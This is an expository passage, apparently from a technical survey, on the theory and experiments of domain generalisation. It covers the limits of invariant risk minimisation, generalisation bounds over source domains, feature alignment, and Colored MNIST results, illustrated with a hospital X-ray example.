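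The sum of the scanner features is stable even though no single one of them is. It averages 3 for patients with pneumonia at both hospitals, and its noise has variance 3 at both, so the best classifier that uses the sum is the same at A and B, which satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. The invariant feature classifies 84% of patients correctly, the sum 96%, and the two together 98%. IRM selects the predictor with the lowest loss among those that meet its constraint, so it selects the pair over the invariant feature alone. At a hospital where the scanner averages have the opposite signs, the pair classifies only 16% of patients correctly.

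Suppose a third hospital, C, has scanner averages of (1, 0, 0). The sum averages 1 there, so its average is no longer the same at every hospital. But three times the first feature, minus the second, plus the third, averages 3 at all three hospitals. Combined with the invariant feature, this weighted sum classifies 91% of patients correctly. Adding a fourth hospital where the scanner features carry no information, with averages of (0, 0, 0), excludes the shortcuts. A weighted sum with the same average everywhere must then average zero at A, B and C, which is only possible if all the weights are zero. The general proof also counts equations. Each domain adds one that the shortcut weights must satisfy, and a non-zero solution exists until the equations outnumber the weights.

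Arjovsky and colleagues' condition depended on the total number of features, whereas this one depends only on the number of shortcuts. The new result also shows that many domains are necessary, which the earlier theorem did not. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with six shortcut dimensions. With up to six domains, IRM mostly matched ERM and failed badly when the shortcuts reversed. With more than six, it did far better than ERM, but training often collapsed to ERM's solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate. For complex data such as images, they expect many more shortcut dimensions than domains.

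The threshold applies to IRM's objective, and other methods can work with fewer domains. Suppose the scanner noise has variance 1 at A and 4 at B. Among patients with the same diagnosis, any combination of features that includes a scanner feature then varies more at B than at A, so with unlimited data two hospitals are enough to find the invariant combinations. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) discuss two methods that project the data to fewer dimensions and then fit a classifier, one by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues and one by Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues. The second is designed so that the required number of domains grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The guarantees for both methods assume infinite data.

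### Nonlinear models

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant on the source domains but isn't. It uses only the invariant features near the average of any source domain and all features everywhere else, as ERM would.

With 100 shortcut dimensions and noise of variance 1, a typical image is about 10 away from its domain's average. If "near" means within about 14, the constructed predictor differs from the invariant one on at most 4 training images in a million. IRM's penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. But images from a hospital far from all the sources almost never count as near, so the predictor behaves like ERM on them. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong for at least about 97.5% of patients.

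This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Its existence means that a near-zero penalty is not evidence of invariance beyond the source domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do just as well as IRM when there are enough source domains to cover the possible targets. They extend their results to risk extrapolation and similar objectives.

An experiment supports the same conclusion. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured whether a classifier could tell from a network's features which domain an image came from. On Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose colour was made to correlate with their label, most methods removed feature differences between the training domains but not between the training and test domains.

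### What the practical penalty misses

IRM's exact constraint compares average labels between domains, whereas IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two can give different results even with two binary features and unlimited data.

Call the features an opacity and a scanner mark. The opacity matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients everywhere. The mark matches it for 80% at one source hospital, 75% at the other and 10% at the target. Labels are +1 or −1, the loss is half the squared error, and outputs are positive when they agree with the opacity:

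| Method | Output when mark agrees with opacity | Output when it disagrees | Loss, source 1 | Loss, source 2 | Loss, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on the mark more than ERM does. Its predictor passes the check because two errors cancel. At the first source hospital, the average label is 0.95 when the features agree and 0.38 when they disagree, so the output is slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rare one. Scaling all the outputs would improve one case and worsen the other by the same amount. A heavier penalty moves the solution further from ERM's and closer to the bad solution. Adding domains doesn't help either if the mark matches the diagnosis for more than 72% of patients in each.

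All three predictors still classify patients by the opacity, so each is right for 90% of patients at the target. Their predicted probabilities are what suffer, which matters if a doctor acts on them. When Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on coloured digits that matched this example, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the theoretical disadvantage did not fully appear.

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while another's loss varies and approaches 0.50 in the worst domain. If the second has a lower loss in the source domains, IRM selects it. The difference is small, but it shows that satisfying the invariance constraint does not guarantee the lowest worst-case loss.

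Finite data cause a different problem. Two samples never have exactly the same average label for the same features, so the exact constraint may leave no useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which the scaling constraint finds the invariant predictor and changed their parameters slightly, for instance from 0.25 to 0.245. The only remaining solution was to output zero for every input. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that the same thing often happened when models were trained with IRMv1, even when the penalty applied only late in training.

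### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large networks can usually label every training example correctly, which makes the IRMv1 penalty ineffective. With squared error, the derivative in IRMv1 is proportional to the average of (prediction − label) × prediction. If every prediction equals its label, the derivative is zero in every domain, whether the network learned opacities or memorised scanner marks. With cross-entropy, the derivative gets close to zero but never reaches it. If the network gives log-odds of 10 in favour of the correct label for every patient, the derivative is about 0.0005 and the penalty, its square, is about 0.0000002. Wald and colleagues prove for linear models that, when the classes can be separated, the IRMv1 penalty favours large margins, as ordinary training does.

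Wald and colleagues prove that in some settings no method can find the invariant classifier among all those that fit the data. They consider linear classifiers, two source domains and many more features than examples. A shortcut works at full strength in the first domain and may be weaker or absent in the second. They choose the signal strengths so that an invariant classifier fits all the training data. Even so, with 99% probability, any learned classifier that fits all the training data with a margin is wrong at least half the time in some possible target domain.

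The proof relies on the data being high-dimensional. A learner has no information about directions that its training examples don't span, so its classifier is in effect a weighted sum of those examples. Every example from the first domain contains the shortcut, and fitting them all with a margin forces the learner to give them substantial weight, so the classifier relies on the shortcut too. In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, IRMv1, risk extrapolation and three other methods beat ERM when there were few features. As the number of features grew, these methods fitted the training data perfectly and their results converged on ERM's.

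Wald and colleagues also propose a fix. They split each domain's data in half and use the first half to train a separate classifier for each domain. They then use the second half to combine the two classifiers under the invariance constraint, fitting only the two weights. Two weights cannot memorise the data, so the constraint has an effect again. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds, a fairness penalty at this stage reduced the gap in missed detections between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The same penalty in ordinary training stopped working at about 1,000 features.

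Bayesian IRM, described in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), addresses scarce data by accounting for uncertainty about the classifier instead of using a single estimate. However, its penalty is still not a reliable guide to test performance. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), variants of Bayesian IRM reached similar penalties on the training domains of Colored MNIST but differed notably in test performance.

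### When the invariant features determine the label

Someone who labels a photograph as a cow looks at the animal, and the grass behind it adds no information about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* argues that most human-labelled data are like this, and proves that IRM has no advantage over ERM on such data.

In the simplest example, a causal feature is 0 or 1, the label equals it, and a shortcut feature usually matches the label. A classifier that predicts 1 when the causal feature plus half the shortcut exceeds 0.75 is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1. No other classifier could do better in any source domain, so this one satisfies IRM's constraint, even with infinitely many domains. But if a new scanner gives the shortcut a value of 2, the classifier predicts 1 whatever the causal feature is.

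The proposed fix is an information bottleneck, which selects the predictor that carries the least information among those that are accurate enough. The causal feature alone has lower entropy than the causal feature and the shortcut together, so the bottleneck excludes the shortcut. For training, the paper replaces entropy with the variance of the output and adds a multiple of that variance to the IRMv1 objective.

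The guarantee requires the target's invariant features to stay within the range seen in the sources. The paper proves that without this condition, no method can guarantee success in linear classification if the source data leave a gap between the classes. Several boundaries fit in the gap equally well but classify patients outside the observed range differently.

Sometimes a shortcut carries information that the causal features lack, as an antibiotic prescription does when it follows a diagnosis. A model trained with the bottleneck alone can then rely on the shortcut because it is simpler, so IRM's constraint is also needed. The paper recommends using both when nobody knows which case applies, but its results support this only partly. In a synthetic test with three domains, the error was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and 0% when the bottleneck was added to either. With six domains, the error was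 2% for ERM with the bottleneck but 43% for IRM with the bottleneck.

With finite data, whether IRM outperforms ERM also depends on where the shortcut comes from. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove that under covariate shift, where IRM does not improve on ERM, the two methods need similar amounts of data. If the shortcut is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with infinite data, while IRM approaches the right predictor. By their bound, halving the distance to that predictor takes about 16 times as many examples. This guarantee covers the cases where IRM is most useful, but it requires a number of domains of the order of nᵖ, for n features and relations that are polynomials of degree p. For 100 features and quadratic relations, that is around 10,000 domains, which is more than the number of hospitals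 in most countries.

### Why domain labels are necessary

An engineer who receives one merged file, with no record of which hospital each X-ray came from, might hope to recover the invariant features from patterns in the data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example has two versions of the world, with an opacity and a scanner mark that match the diagnosis at these rates:

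| | Opacity, hospital A | Opacity, hospital B | Mark, hospital A | Mark, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| World 2 | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The opacity is invariant in world 1 and the mark in world 2. If the hospitals are the same size and the two features err independently, both worlds produce the same merged file. In it, the opacity is right 75% of the time, the mark is right 85% of the time, and both are right at once 63.75% of the time. No algorithm can use the merged file alone to tell which world produced it, although IRM can if it is given the hospital labels. Lin and colleagues prove that every merged distribution can also be explained by a world with different invariant features.

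Methods that infer the domains avoid this result by adding an assumption, often that an ordinary ERM model will learn mainly the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, EIIL, on coloured digits. Its accuracy in the shifted test domain was 67% when shape was the invariant feature and 18% when colour was. IRM with the true domain labels got 66% and 85% respectively. Lin and colleagues suggest constructing the domains from extra information, such as the time or place of each record. This requires knowing which extra variables track the changes in the shortcuts.

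### Computational cost and necessary conditions

Even with domain labels and unlimited data, finding an invariant predictor may take too long. Invariant causal prediction, for example, relies on an exhaustive search. Gu, Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant predictor exists across two domains is NP-hard, even when all relations are linear. An algorithm that is fast in every case is therefore unlikely to exist, though a fast method may still work on data with a helpful structure.

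Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ask which conditions a model must meet to be optimal in every domain, and which would be enough. They assume that the sources cover all values of the causal features. Two conditions are necessary. The model must be optimal in every source domain, and its representation must keep all the information in the input about the invariant features. Optimality in the sources becomes sufficient with any one of three additions:

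- a representation that depends only on the invariant features
- source domains that cover every combination of causal and shortcut features
- optimal performance on altered copies of the data, for every alteration that preserves the invariant features

With only a few source domains, an engineer cannot check any of these additions. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods such as feature alignment pursue them anyway and may violate the necessary conditions as a result. Suppose an opacity and a fluid level both indicate pneumonia and always occur together in the sources. A representation that keeps only the fluid level predicts equally well on the sources but fails at a hospital where patients have only the opacity. Vuong and colleagues see this as a reason why ensembles have performed better, since they combine several models and so tend to retain more of the useful features.

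Galstyan and colleagues found a loss of this kind on Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where making the features more alike across domains made them less useful on unseen domains. However, the causal model of Vuong and colleagues assumes that shortcuts add no information about the label once the causal features are known. This assumption excludes cases like the antibiotics example, where a predictor must use the shortcut to be optimal in every source domain.

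### Conditions, guarantees and failures

| Condition | Guarantee | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture of features, unlimited data (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | IRM ignores shortcuts if domains outnumber shortcut dimensions | With fewer domains, IRM's best solution uses shortcuts |
| Nonlinear mixture (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | None for targets far from the sources | A near-zero penalty is compatible with ERM's behaviour there |
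| Two binary features, unlimited data (Kamath and colleagues) | Exact IRM finds the invariant predictor | IRMv1 can depend on the shortcut more than ERM does |
| More features than examples (Wald and colleagues) | A two-stage method can keep worst-case error low | Classifiers that fit all the data can be wrong at least half the time |
| Invariant features determine the label (*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck*) | The bottleneck removes shortcuts if the target's invariant features stay in range | ERM and IRM can both keep shortcuts |
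| Shortcut is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it (Ahuja and colleagues) | IRM approaches the invariant predictor, given very many domains | ERM stays biased with infinite data |
| No domain labels (Lin and colleagues) | None without extra information or assumptions | Different invariant features fit the same merged data |
| Few source domains (Vuong and colleagues) | None that source data can confirm | Enforcing invariance can discard features that the target needs |

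## What theory says about adding source domains

In the proofs about IRM, the number of domains matters because each new domain adds an equation that a shortcut must satisfy. Statistical learning theory gives another reason the number matters. If hospitals A, B and C are drawn at random from a larger population, they are a sample of three, and we can learn little from so small a sample about the next hospital, however many X-rays each one supplies.

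### Domains as random draws

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), the full version of the blood-cell work, sets out the sampling model. Each source patient is drawn from a distribution over domains, and labelled cells are then drawn from that patient's own distribution. The target patient is drawn independently from the same distribution over domains. The aim is a low average loss over new patients drawn this way.

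Their model allows the labelling rule to differ between patients. Their classifier also sees the new patient's unlabelled cells, so it can adjust to a rule that depends on how the cells are distributed. One term in their error bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of patients. Another term depends on the number of cells per patient. Adding patients does not reduce this second term, because the method must estimate each patient's distribution from that patient's cells alone.

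*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* requires the error to be below a threshold, say 30%, in nearly every new domain, rather than just low on average. The number of training domains needed is determined, up to logarithmic factors, by the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that can be shattered. If the domains are hospitals, a set of them is shattered when, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some available classifier has an error clearly below the threshold at every hospital in one group and above it at every hospital in the other. If all the hospitals are similar enough, the dimension is 1 even for a very flexible class of models.

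### The bound of Gouk and colleagues

For ordinary pooled training, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, prove a bound with one term for examples and one for domains. They assume covariate shift and a loss between 0 and 1. With m source domains and n examples from each:

E[ max over f of (L(f) − L̂(f)) ] ≤ 2·R(examples) + 2·R(domains)

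- L(f) is the expected loss of model f in a newly drawn domain, and L̂(f) is its average loss on the training data. The left-hand side is therefore the expected gap for the model that looks most misleadingly good in training.
- R(examples) is the Rademacher complexity of the class of models, which measures how well the class can fit noise. Toss a coin for each of the mn training examples, and look for a model with high losses on the heads and low losses on the tails. The more closely some model can match the coins, the higher the complexity. For typical classes it shrinks as 1/√(mn).
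- R(domains) repeats the exercise with one coin per domain, using each model's expected loss in that domain. It measures how far a model could suit the particular hospitals in the sample, and it typically shrinks as 1/√m. The number of examples does not appear in it.

Leaving out constants, which depend on the class of models, the two rates compare as follows:

| Source domains | 1/√(mn), 1,000 examples each | 1/√(mn), 100,000 examples each | 1/√m |
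|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.0058 | 0.00058 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.0018 | 0.00018 | 0.058 |

The same arithmetic applies to a single fixed classifier. Suppose its error averages 10% across all hospitals, with a standard deviation of 6 points between them. An estimate of that average from three hospitals has a standard error of 3.5 points, whether each hospital provides 1,000 X-rays or 100,000. With 1,000 X-rays per hospital, the standard error falls to 1.1 points for 30 hospitals and 0.35 for 300.

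The bound needs a further allowance for an unlucky sample of domains if it is to hold with high confidence and not just on average. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, includes this allowance. At 95% confidence, it is 2.56 for 3 domains, 0.81 for 30 and 0.26 for 300. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for 3 domains, and the allowance falls below 0.1 only at about 2,000. The later version replaces the allowance with a term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows, which cannot be right for randomly drawn domains. For a single fixed classifier the complexity terms vanish, so the formula would imply that we could learn its average error over all hospitals from just three, given enough X-rays.

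Gouk and colleagues also prove that no training method can improve on the rate of 1/√(mn) + 1/√m in the hardest problems with covariate shift. Part of the proof considers domains that each contain only one distinct example. For instance, a thousand copies of one X-ray from each of three hospitals would give any algorithm only three distinct X-rays to learn from. Gouk and colleagues suggest that this limit helps explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no specialised method that reliably beat well-tuned ERM.

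The theorem is only a partial explanation because its limit applies to the hardest problems. A method could still do better on problems with extra structure, such as a causal feature, by exploiting that structure. The theorem also concerns average loss over newly drawn domains. A method that protects against a rare hospital where a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses could be useful without improving that average.

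The resulting advice is to use simpler or more heavily regularised models for new hospitals than for new patients at the training hospitals, because a flexible model can overfit to the hospitals as well as to the patients. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of regularisation by holding out whole domains.

### When a few domains are enough

Gouk and colleagues show that if no two domains are more than a distance σ apart, σ can replace the domain term in the bound. Suppose hospitals differ only in the share of patients under 60. The distance between two hospitals is then at most the difference in their shares, which is 0.5 if one has 80% and the other 30%. This guarantee is loose, since the classifier's error rose by only 5 points in the earlier example with these shares.

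The domain term also disappears if every kind of patient appears at every hospital and no kind is more than ρ times as common at one as at another. The gap between ERM and the best available model is then at most 2ρ·R(examples) plus (ρ − 1) times the training error. In the age example, older patients make up 20% of patients at one hospital and 70% at the other, so ρ is 3.5. If the model has no training error, enough X-rays will make the bound small, even if they all come from one hospital. A training error of 7% adds 17.5 points to the bound. The result holds only if the model class contains the true labelling rule, or nearly does, and it fails if hospital D has a scanner whose images could never occur at A.

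*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives conditions under which adding domains lowers the number of examples needed per domain, but never below a fixed minimum, even with infinitely many domains. The paper also notes that a few source domains can be enough if they differ sufficiently from one another, so their diversity matters as well as their number.

### Feature alignment

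Engineers who cannot get data from more hospitals may use feature alignment to make the features from the existing ones more similar. In domain-adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the features which hospital an X-ray came from. The main network is trained to predict the diagnosis while making the discriminator's predictions less accurate. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences in feature covariances between domains, without using a discriminator.

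Both methods began in domain adaptation, where the domains to align are a labelled source S and an unlabelled target T. The theory behind them is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Apart from sampling error, it has this form:

error in T ≤ error in S + d(S, T) + λ*

Here d(S, T) measures how different the inputs are in the two domains. It is based on the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree in S and how often they disagree in T, and it can be estimated from unlabelled data. The last term, λ*, is the lowest total error that any single model in the class can achieve on the two domains. Alignment reduces d, and ordinary training reduces the source error. Neither controls λ*, which can't be measured without target labels.

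Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* how alignment can make λ* worse. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains, so λ* is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains perfectly, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the label is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Every classifier is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one of the domains, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

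### When label frequencies differ

Alignment causes a more basic problem if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at hospital A have pneumonia, and 500 of 1,000 at hospital B. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of patients at both. If it flags 100 at each, it could be perfect at A but must miss at least 400 cases at B. However many it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. Without alignment, a classifier could be perfect at both hospitals if the disease is clearly visible on the X-rays.

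Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers imperfect alignment:

error in S + error in T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

The Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The inequality applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. With prevalences of 10% and 50% and perfectly matched features, the total error must be at least 7 points. Simple counting gives a much stronger bound of 40 points, but the formula shows that the minimum error rises gradually as the features become more alike.

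They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In four such tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the source kept rising. The theorem gives reason to expect this pattern, although the collections also differed in other ways.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls plain alignment "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. In domain generalisation the engineer has labels from every source, and so can either resample the hospitals to equal prevalence before aligning them or align patients with and without pneumonia separately. Either method removes the conflict among the sources but does not ensure that a classifier trained at the artificial prevalence will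 suit hospital D, whose disease rate is unknown.

### Curvature of the representation space

A bound from November 2026 adds geometry to the random-draw theory. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, treat each domain as a point in a space of distributions. The distance between two points is the cost of moving the probability mass of one distribution until it matches the other. Under covariate shift, and with probability at least 1 − 3δ, they bound the gap between expected loss in new domains and average training loss by the sum of four terms:

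- a complexity term with one coin per domain, as in the bound of Gouk and colleagues
- a complexity term for the examples within each domain
- a sampling term of order √(ln(2/δ)/n) for the examples
- a sampling term of order √(ln(2/δ)·(C − 1)/(m·K)) for the domains

The last term is new and contains K, a lower limit on the curvature of the space in which the network represents its inputs. Flat space has zero curvature, spheres have positive curvature, and smaller spheres are more curved. The proof depends on how much the average loss could change if one source domain were swapped for another. Positive curvature limits how far one domain's distribution must be moved to match the other's, so one unrepresentative source domain affects the average loss less. In the formula, quadrupling K reduces this term as much as quadrupling the number of source domains.

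C measures how far domains can differ from the average domain. Suppose again that hospitals differ only in age mix, and that half of all patients are under 60. If that share ranges from 40% to 60% across hospitals, C is 1.04. If it ranges from 20% to 80%, C is 1.36 and the last term is three times as large, so offsetting the increase would take nine times as many source hospitals. In this theory, more sources help, but the task is harder when the possible targets are more varied.

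The case for curvature is weaker than the case for m. Halving every coordinate of a representation and doubling the classifier's weights quadruples the representation's curvature but leaves every prediction unchanged. The proof rules this out by assuming that losses change slowly with distance, so curvature helps only if something keeps the classifier's weights from growing.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of curvature using three image collections: PACS, Office-Home (about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of household and office objects in four styles) and Digits-DG (four sets of digit images). They made a network place its features on several spheres of equal radius and varied the radius. In most cases, smaller spheres gave a smaller gap between target error and source training error. The exception was PACS with photographs as the target, where the gap was small at every radius.

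The paper acknowledges that training accuracy also changed with the radius, which makes the gap between source and target error hard to interpret. For example, a model with 2% source error and 22% target error has a gap of 20 points, while one with 10% and 25% has a gap of 15 points but is worse on both source and target. The theorem also requires positive curvature across the whole representation space, which a collection of separate spheres does not generally have.

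Their second experiment varied the number of source domains. For each of the 12 possible targets, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on one, two, three or six sources, with three random seeds. The gap generally shrank as sources were added, as the theory predicts, with two exceptions. With photographs as the target in PACS, the results fluctuated without a clear trend. With clip art as the target in Office-Home, the number of sources made little difference. Wang and colleagues conjecture that photographs resemble one of the other PACS styles, so that even one source is enough, and that clip art is so distinctive that the other Office-Home styles cover it poorly. The experiment did not test either explanation.

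The experiment also does not establish that the number of domains caused the improvement. The paper doesn't mention holding the total amount of data constant. With photographs held out, the three remaining PACS styles contain 8,321 images together, whereas each one alone contains between 2,048 and 3,929. In the condition with six sources, only three were real. The other three were blends made with MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of images from different domains, so they were not new random draws. The experiment again measured the gap, which can shrink because a model fits three styles less closely than one.

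### Random sampling and real collections

The theories of random draws all assume that the source domains are drawn independently from the population that will supply the target. This is plausible for a laboratory's archive of past patients if the next patient comes to the same laboratory. It is much less plausible for hospitals, because those that contribute data tend to have digital archives, research staff and permission to share, while the software may be used in a rural clinic with none of these. Ten hospitals in one chain, with the same scanners and protocols, also count as fewer than ten independent draws. Researchers chose the four styles in PACS, and it is unclear what population of styles these would represent.

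Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, object that a distribution over all possible domains has no rigorous definition. The mathematical problem is smaller than this objection suggests, because Blanchard and colleagues define theirs on a specified space of distributions. In practice, though, nobody can say which population a given set of hospitals came from.

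Even if the source domains were a perfect random sample, the theory would mainly limit the average error across domains. Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to get from that average to a bound for a single new domain. For the classifier with an average error of 10% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the bound guarantees only that the error at a new hospital is at most 28%, with 90% confidence.

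Other bounds compare the target with mixtures of the sources and do not rely on random sampling. They limit the target error to a weighted average of the source errors, plus the distance from the target to the nearest mixture, plus terms for how much the domains and their labelling rules differ. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* develops these bounds further. Adding a source hospital can bring the nearest mixture closer to D, never further away, but it can also increase the differences among the sources. Whether the bound improves therefore depends on where D lies, and the engineer has no data from D to determine this.

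## Experiments with planted shortcuts

It is hard to be certain which features of a chest X-ray are shortcuts, so researchers who want to test methods on a known shortcut plant one themselves. They add a feature to existing data, set how often it matches the label in each source domain, and reverse that relationship in the target domain.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to try out IRM on images. It starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, and gives each image a label and a colour:

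1. Images of 0 to 4 get the label 0, and images of 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of images switch to the other label. The result is the label that the model has to predict.
3. Images labelled 1 become red and images labelled 0 become green, except for a random share that get the other colour. This share is 20% in the first source domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the target.

Colour therefore matches the label for 80% and 90% of images in the two source domains but only 10% in the target. The digit matches the label for 75% of images in all three domains, because of the second step, so a classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. A classifier that uses only colour is right for 85% of source images on average. Using both features doesn't improve on this, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree in the source domains.

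The source domains contain the evidence that IRM needs. In both domains, 75% of the images of 5 to 9 have the label 1, but the share of red images with that label is about 80% in one domain and 90% in the other, which violates IRM's constraint. In a two-feature version with these numbers, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1's constraint selects the digit alone, unlike in the example where the opacity was the stronger feature.

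Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks and reported these averages over ten runs, shown here with the two calculated values:

| Classifier | Accuracy in the sources | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's source accuracy was above 85%, so the network had probably memorised some of the noisy labels as well as using colour. IRM was 17 points less accurate than ERM on the source domains but 50 points more accurate on the target domain, where it came within about 6 points of the greyscale model.

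### How researchers chose the penalty weight

IRM's result depends on λ, the weight of the invariance penalty. *Fishr* (2021) reuses the original settings and reports that they came from a random search of 50 trials. The selected λ was about 91,257, with a warm-up of 190 iterations.

Source accuracy doesn't help in choosing λ here, because a model that relies on colour scores higher on new source images (85%) than one that relies on the digit (75%). Researchers have often used target data to choose it instead. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) calls this standard practice for Colored MNIST and acknowledges that even the ranges of settings it searched were based on target performance.

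Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared two ways of choosing settings, using each of the three domains as the target in turn. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out source images, ERM averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. Choosing them on data from the target instead raised ERM's average to 58.5% and IRM's to 70.2%.

Those averages combine very different results for different targets. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, report each target separately. With the reversed domain as the target and no target data for choosing settings, ERM and IRM both scored 10.0%, exactly what colour alone would give. With target data, ERM scored 26.5% and IRM 51.0%. ERM had the same access to target data, so that access can't fully explain IRM's lead. But IRM's 51.0% is about what guessing would achieve on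 a two-class task, and well below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported.

Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method, TCRI, learns one set of features meant for every domain and another specific to each domain, and trains the two to be independent among images with the same label. They chose its settings by how independent the two sets were on source data. Two versions scored 50.6% and 53.0% in the reversed domain and between 54.7% and 60.1% in the others. TCRI avoided ERM's collapse but was only slightly better than guessing in every domain.

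ERM reached 71.8% and 72.8% accuracy when the target was one of the two ordinary domains, close to the 75% ceiling. In those tests, one of the two sources was the reversed domain. Colour matched the label for 10% of images in that domain and for 80% or 90% in the other source, so it matched only 45% or 50% of the time in the pooled data and was almost useless for prediction. ERM always had two source domains, but its target accuracy was either 10% or about 72%, depending on which two they were.

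### Adding a third source domain

Salaudeen and Koyejo tested this more directly by adding a third source domain. In one version, colour matched the label for 70% of the new domain's images, so the shortcut pointed the same way as in the first two sources, only more weakly. In the other, it matched for 20%, so the shortcut was reversed. The target was again the domain where colour matches for 10%. They averaged three trials and chose all settings with target data:

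| How often colour matches the label in each source | In the pooled sources | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 71.4% |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives extra weight to the source domains where the model's loss is highest. When the shortcut had the same direction in the third domain as in the first two, Group DRO became more accurate in the target domain and the other three methods became less accurate. When the third domain reversed the shortcut, Group DRO came within 4 points of the ceiling, and ERM closed about half of its gap to the ceiling.

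The second column explains much of the pattern, assuming source domains of equal size. When the 70% domain is added, colour is right for 80% of source images, still more often than the digit, so following colour still gives the highest source accuracy. When the 20% domain is added instead, colour is right for only 63%, and the best pooled classifier follows the digit. Both versions have three source domains, so the number of sources matters less here than how the third domain's shortcut differs from the shortcut in the other two.

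The reversed source is also very similar to the target, with a match rate of 20% compared with the target's 10%. The equivalent for a hospital would be a training site where the scanner mark already predicts the opposite diagnosis. An engineer who doesn't know which features are shortcuts has no simple way to look for such a site.

Salaudeen and Koyejo found a similar pattern in PACS after regrouping its images. In one domain, the dogs, objects and people came from cartoons and the other animals came from paintings. A second domain swapped the two styles, and photographs formed a third. With the mixed domains as targets, ERM scored 31.2% and 42.8%, both worse than guessing. With photographs as the target, the training data included both pairings of style and content, and ERM scored 97.6%. This comparison is weaker evidence because photographs were already the easiest style in PACS.

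### Starting points and training schedules

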